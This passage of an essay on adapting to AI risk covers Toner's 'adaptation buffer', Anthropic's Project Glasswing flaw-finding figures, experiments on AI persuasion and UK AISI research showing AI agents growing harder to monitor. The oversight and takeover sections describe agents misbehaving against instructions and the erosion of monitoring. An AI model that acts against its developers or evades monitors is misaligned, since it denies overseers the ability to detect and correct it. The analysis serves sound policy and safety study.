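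Smallpox is evidence for both sides. A new technology eventually eliminated a virus that was already killing people, as one would expect from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. But this took about 180 years from Jenner's first vaccination, even though governments knew for most of that time how to prevent the disease. Humanity could survive that delay because smallpox was never going to kill everyone, but a similar delay would be too dangerous with a threat that might permanently end human control.

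Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period. This is a large omission, because many people who expect the risk to fall expect AI to be the reason. A single authority with advanced AI might prevent wars, engineered pandemics and the creation of dangerous rival systems. But the outcome would depend on who controlled the AI. Spanish officials protected people in Mexico from smallpox while continuing to rule them. If an AI system prevented every other disaster but permanently took away people's control over their future, that could still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, even if everyone survived.

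## Are defenses against AI being built faster than new weaknesses appear?

In the earlier model, people become safer only if defenses close the gap faster than new AI systems widen it. Nobody has measured those two rates for AI as a whole, so the evidence must come from particular weaknesses. In 2026, AI systems found software flaws much faster than people could check and fix them, and AI agents became harder to monitor. It is unknown whether people are learning to resist persuasion by AI.

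### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in leading AI models and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner was responding to people who want to keep dangerous AI from spreading at all because they fear terrorists could use it to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding powerful models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and building in safeguards against misuse. Toner shares the fear but expects the plan to fail over any period longer than a couple of years, because the cost of reproducing a given ability falls so quickly.

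Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner thinks AI capabilities do become easier to build in this way, although real bombs have not.

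Defenders can get more time if researchers forecast dangerous capabilities or developers delay the release of freely available models. Suppose a dangerous capability appears in a leading model in January, and in July anyone can download a model that has it. Defenders have six months to prepare. If researchers had predicted the capability the previous July, preparation could have started six months sooner. If developers also held back the downloadable models until the following January, defenders would have 18 months in total. Toner supports both forecasting and short delays like this one, but wants governments to use the time for large defensive projects, such as training the companies that run power and water systems or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

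### How long does the buffer last?

Toner writes that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The two figures are compatible, because a model can be free to download long before it is small enough for a home computer. A criminal group could run such a model sooner by renting a few servers.

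AI is also getting cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $100,000 worth of AI today would need about $7,700 worth in a year and $600 worth in two. Some abilities get cheaper much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

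Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of using a capability, but the buffer ends when people who would misuse the capability can get it without safeguards. A cheap model doesn't end the buffer if it reliably refuses to help with hacking, and an expensive one without safeguards may end it only for well-funded attackers. Still, both kinds of evidence suggest defenders should plan on having only months, or a year or two at best. As Toner notes, the buffer can also end without warning if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

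For AI takeover, there may be no buffer. Toner says the argument covers only people misusing AI, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that are themselves the threat. A terrorist has to wait for a capability to spread, but a leading model that acts against its developers already has it. Defenders would have time to prepare only between a correct forecast and the system's creation, and for as long as the developer keeps the system securely contained.

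### What adapting involves

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what a society could do with the time. It divides the path to harm from AI into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on AI companies act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. The paper groups adaptations by the step they interrupt.

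In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff names and contact details private, which they call avoidance. It can train staff to spot fake emails, so that fewer attempts succeed (defense). It can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by keeping false documents alongside the real ones on its servers (remedy).

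Choosing among such measures takes a cycle of three steps. People identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. The first step can begin early. For example, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

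Each step can also stall. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harm may become permanent if it goes unchecked even for a while. This warning matters most for the last of their three examples, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. They propose that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as regulators break up companies. But an agency can do this only while it has more power than those systems.

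### Software: finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software security has the most data, because one AI company tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to fix the flaws first.

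Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. By October, the company had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Neither figure shows how many flaws were repaired.

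Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It publishes a ledger that lets outsiders follow what happens to these flaws after they are discovered. The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on which flaws are counted.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Number | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Severe flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
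| May 22 | All flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September 8 | All findings | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| November 2 | All findings | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's update and the second from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The last two come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares successive versions of the ledger. Between September and November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and recorded 15 more fixes, or one fix for nearly 800 new findings.

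The last two rows make the repairs look worse than they are, because most of the findings are still unconfirmed and the maintainers haven't heard about them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had enough people to check only about 6,000. At that pace, about 1,000 a month, the other 23,000 would take almost two years to check even if the scans stopped. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate the buffer at a few months.

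The ledger probably also misses some fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that in September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But even 421 patched flaws were only 1.6% of the findings at the time.

Fixing a flaw is slow because someone has to reproduce it, check that nobody has already fixed it, report it to the maintainers and wait for them to design a repair. A severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and users then have to install the new version. Maintainers were already dealing with many poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. While findings wait, other people discover the same flaws. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600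 in November.

Anthropic says that 90.6% of the 1,752 severe-looking findings that experts had checked by May were real, and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Where the ledger gives both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that skips human checking. The team rejected 19, rated six as minor and had not yet judged the rest.

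Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also looked for attacks. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws in public catalogs that he could credit to Anthropic, and he concludes that the danger has been oversold. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds "something fishy about the data" and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing details. Both the company and its critics have commercial interests (VulnCheck sells information about which flaws matter), but anyone can check the records behind Garrity's counts. The low number of attacks is reassuring about the first seven months, though it is weaker evidence about what will happen once attackers have equally good models, because the program was designed to give defenders a head start.

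Repairs go much faster when a company fixes its own code. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times its usual number of patches in one release.

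The gap may well be closing for large software companies, but for open-source software it is probably widening for now. Many of the flaws have been there for years, but finding one used to take rare skill. AI removes that protection immediately, even though the flaws still have to be fixed one by one. If the models keep improving, they may eventually take over the checking and repairing too, and the backlog could then shrink as quickly as it grew. However, The Hacker News warns that patches written by AI can introduce new security problems.

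### Persuasion: do warnings help?

Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading language models were already about as persuasive as people. They suggest defenses including public awareness campaigns and tools that identify AI-generated material. These rely on people being harder to persuade when they know they are dealing with AI.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested that assumption in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that the author was AI, others that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

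With roughly 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. A label is also a mild warning, since it names the author without suggesting the message is misleading. But the result is a problem for rules that rely on disclosure alone, because participants noticed the label, believed it and were persuaded anyway.

People can deliberately make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

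Holding back the largest models would give limited protection against persuasion, since a campaign could train a smaller model for the purpose. The buffer that matters for hacking may hardly exist for persuasion.

Both experiments lasted a single session, so neither shows how years of daily conversation with AI would affect people. They might learn to discount its arguments, as many people have learned to ignore advertisements, or they might come to trust it more. Making people too suspicious is also risky. Bernardi and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", in which a politician caught on a genuine recording dismisses it as fake, and voters who have heard many warnings about fakes believe the denial. Teaching the public to doubt what it sees might therefore make people more vulnerable to another kind of deception, a side effect that smallpox vaccination didn't have.

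It is therefore unknown whether this gap is closing. The simplest defense failed in one good test, and nobody yet knows whether people will adapt on their own.

### Oversight: a defense that is getting weaker

The third weakness concerns AI systems that act against their instructions, which is closer to takeover than criminal hacking is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, studies whether people can detect this. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

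The usual method is to have a second AI system monitor the first. The monitor reads an agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes while planning them, or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. Monitoring matters because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) refers to several recent incidents in which agents misbehaved, including one during the institute's own testing.

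In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast based on a review of published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. It concluded that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. AISI then tracked those foundations in the models it tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December many of them were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

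Monitors still work some of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend toward harder-to-monitor models will reverse on its own. The tests measure whether a monitor would catch a system that misbehaved, not how often systems try to misbehave. A model can become harder to monitor while also becoming better behaved. But people use monitors because they can't be sure how a model will behave, and without them any claim of good behavior would be harder to check.

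This gap is the most clearly widening of the three. Software defenders are improving but can't keep up, whereas here an existing defense is becoming less effective because the systems it monitors are changing. That makes the problem more like influenza than smallpox. In the earlier model, d is falling while g continues.

In response, AISI proposes developing better practices with the companies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several methods for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI hopes that shared practices will later become formal standards, but it isn't asking for the power to impose them. Developers would therefore have to keep their models easy to monitor voluntarily, even if a competitor's less transparent model worked better.

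### Resilience or restriction?

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should respond to misuse mainly by building resilience. They argue that restricting access relies on a single barrier. If someone finds a cheaper way to train powerful models, that barrier fails everywhere at once, leaving a society that relied on it unprepared. Defenses spread across hospitals, software companies and laboratories don't all fail together.

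Critics of restrictions on AI also argue that they would be hard to enforce without broad government powers. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent because the basic techniques are public. To stop AI from spreading, a government would have to control which models researchers may publish and who may use the rest, and it would need more powers each time the technology advanced. Those rules would fall mostly on companies and users who had done nothing wrong. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

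Their best example comes from software security. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws by feeding other software huge numbers of unusual inputs, far faster than a person could. Anyone could download them, including criminals. But fuzzers ended up improving security because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and so used the tools more effectively.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Even with an AI system's advice, an attacker has to buy materials, use specialized equipment and master laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, and these measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

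One objection is that resilience takes longer to build than the buffer lasts. A hospital may need years to replace its old computers, and a few months' warning won't change that. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they recall that when internet worms first appeared, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. They concede that limiting access might help in the short run, and that one reason restrictions look tempting is that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work resilience requires.

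Toner similarly concedes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and possibly superintelligent AI, "I don't particularly like our chances."

The Glasswing figures support the objection more than the fuzzer example does. Defenders got the better tool first, as Kapoor and Narayanan would want, and the companies with enough staff benefited. But there were too few people to check findings and repair flaws, and early access to a model did little to change that. This is a reason to pay maintainers and testers now, before the next capability arrives, and to accept modest delays, since each extra month would let Anthropic's reviewers check about another thousand findings. Indefinite restriction would need much stronger evidence, and it probably can't be enforced against misuse of widely copied models.

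The case for resilience is weakest for AI takeover, because people might get no chance to recover. This makes restrictions on the most advanced systems easier to justify. Toner notes that restrictions are also more practical for these systems, because training one takes hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide.

### Who gets protected first?

When a defense is scarce, someone has to decide who gets it. In 1832 Lewis Cass chose which peoples federal doctors would visit, and in 2026 Anthropic chose which organizations could use Mythos Preview.

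Project Glasswing started with about 50 organizations, including some of the largest technology companies. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, which the Cloud Security Alliance says were in more than 15 countries. All of the new organizations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In October, Anthropic opened access to more security professionals through a program with three levels, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The lowest level covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software, and the next adds authorized test attacks. A small number of organizations can apply for the third level, which has the fewest safeguards.

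In a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all of them for ordinary users. Its safeguards blocked 46 at the program's lowest level and none at the next, where the model completed 34. A hospital's only computer technician, with no security credentials, can therefore get far less help than a professional testing firm.

Unlike Cass, Anthropic has a good reason to limit access, because attackers could use the model too. Starting with widely used software also protects people who never use the model. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no Glasswing partner.

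But a fix protects only those who install it. Poorer countries are likely to have fewer security staff and more old equipment that no longer receives updates, so a published fix may leave them worse off for a time, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Their governments and banks also use locally written software that no Glasswing partner has reason to scan. If partners work in 15 or 20 countries, well over 150 others have none. No one has yet compared how quickly rich and poor countries are patching these flaws, so this argument is inferred from their circumstances.

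Giving every country the same tools would not make them equally able to defend themselves. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well countries could cope with advanced AI, treats resilience as depending on a society's resources and on how its government and institutions use them. A ministry without engineers or a budget can learn from a list of a thousand flaws that it is in danger, but it can do little to fix them.

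Open-source projects face the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the free service that sends reports without human checking, accepts established projects that are critical to security, and Anthropic says it is meant for those already able to keep up with serious reports. That restriction is sensible because more reports wouldn't help a volunteer who is already overwhelmed. Anthropic is also supporting a foundation that helps maintainers deal with reports. But the projects with the fewest people still get the least scanning, and some of them are probably part of products used by millions.
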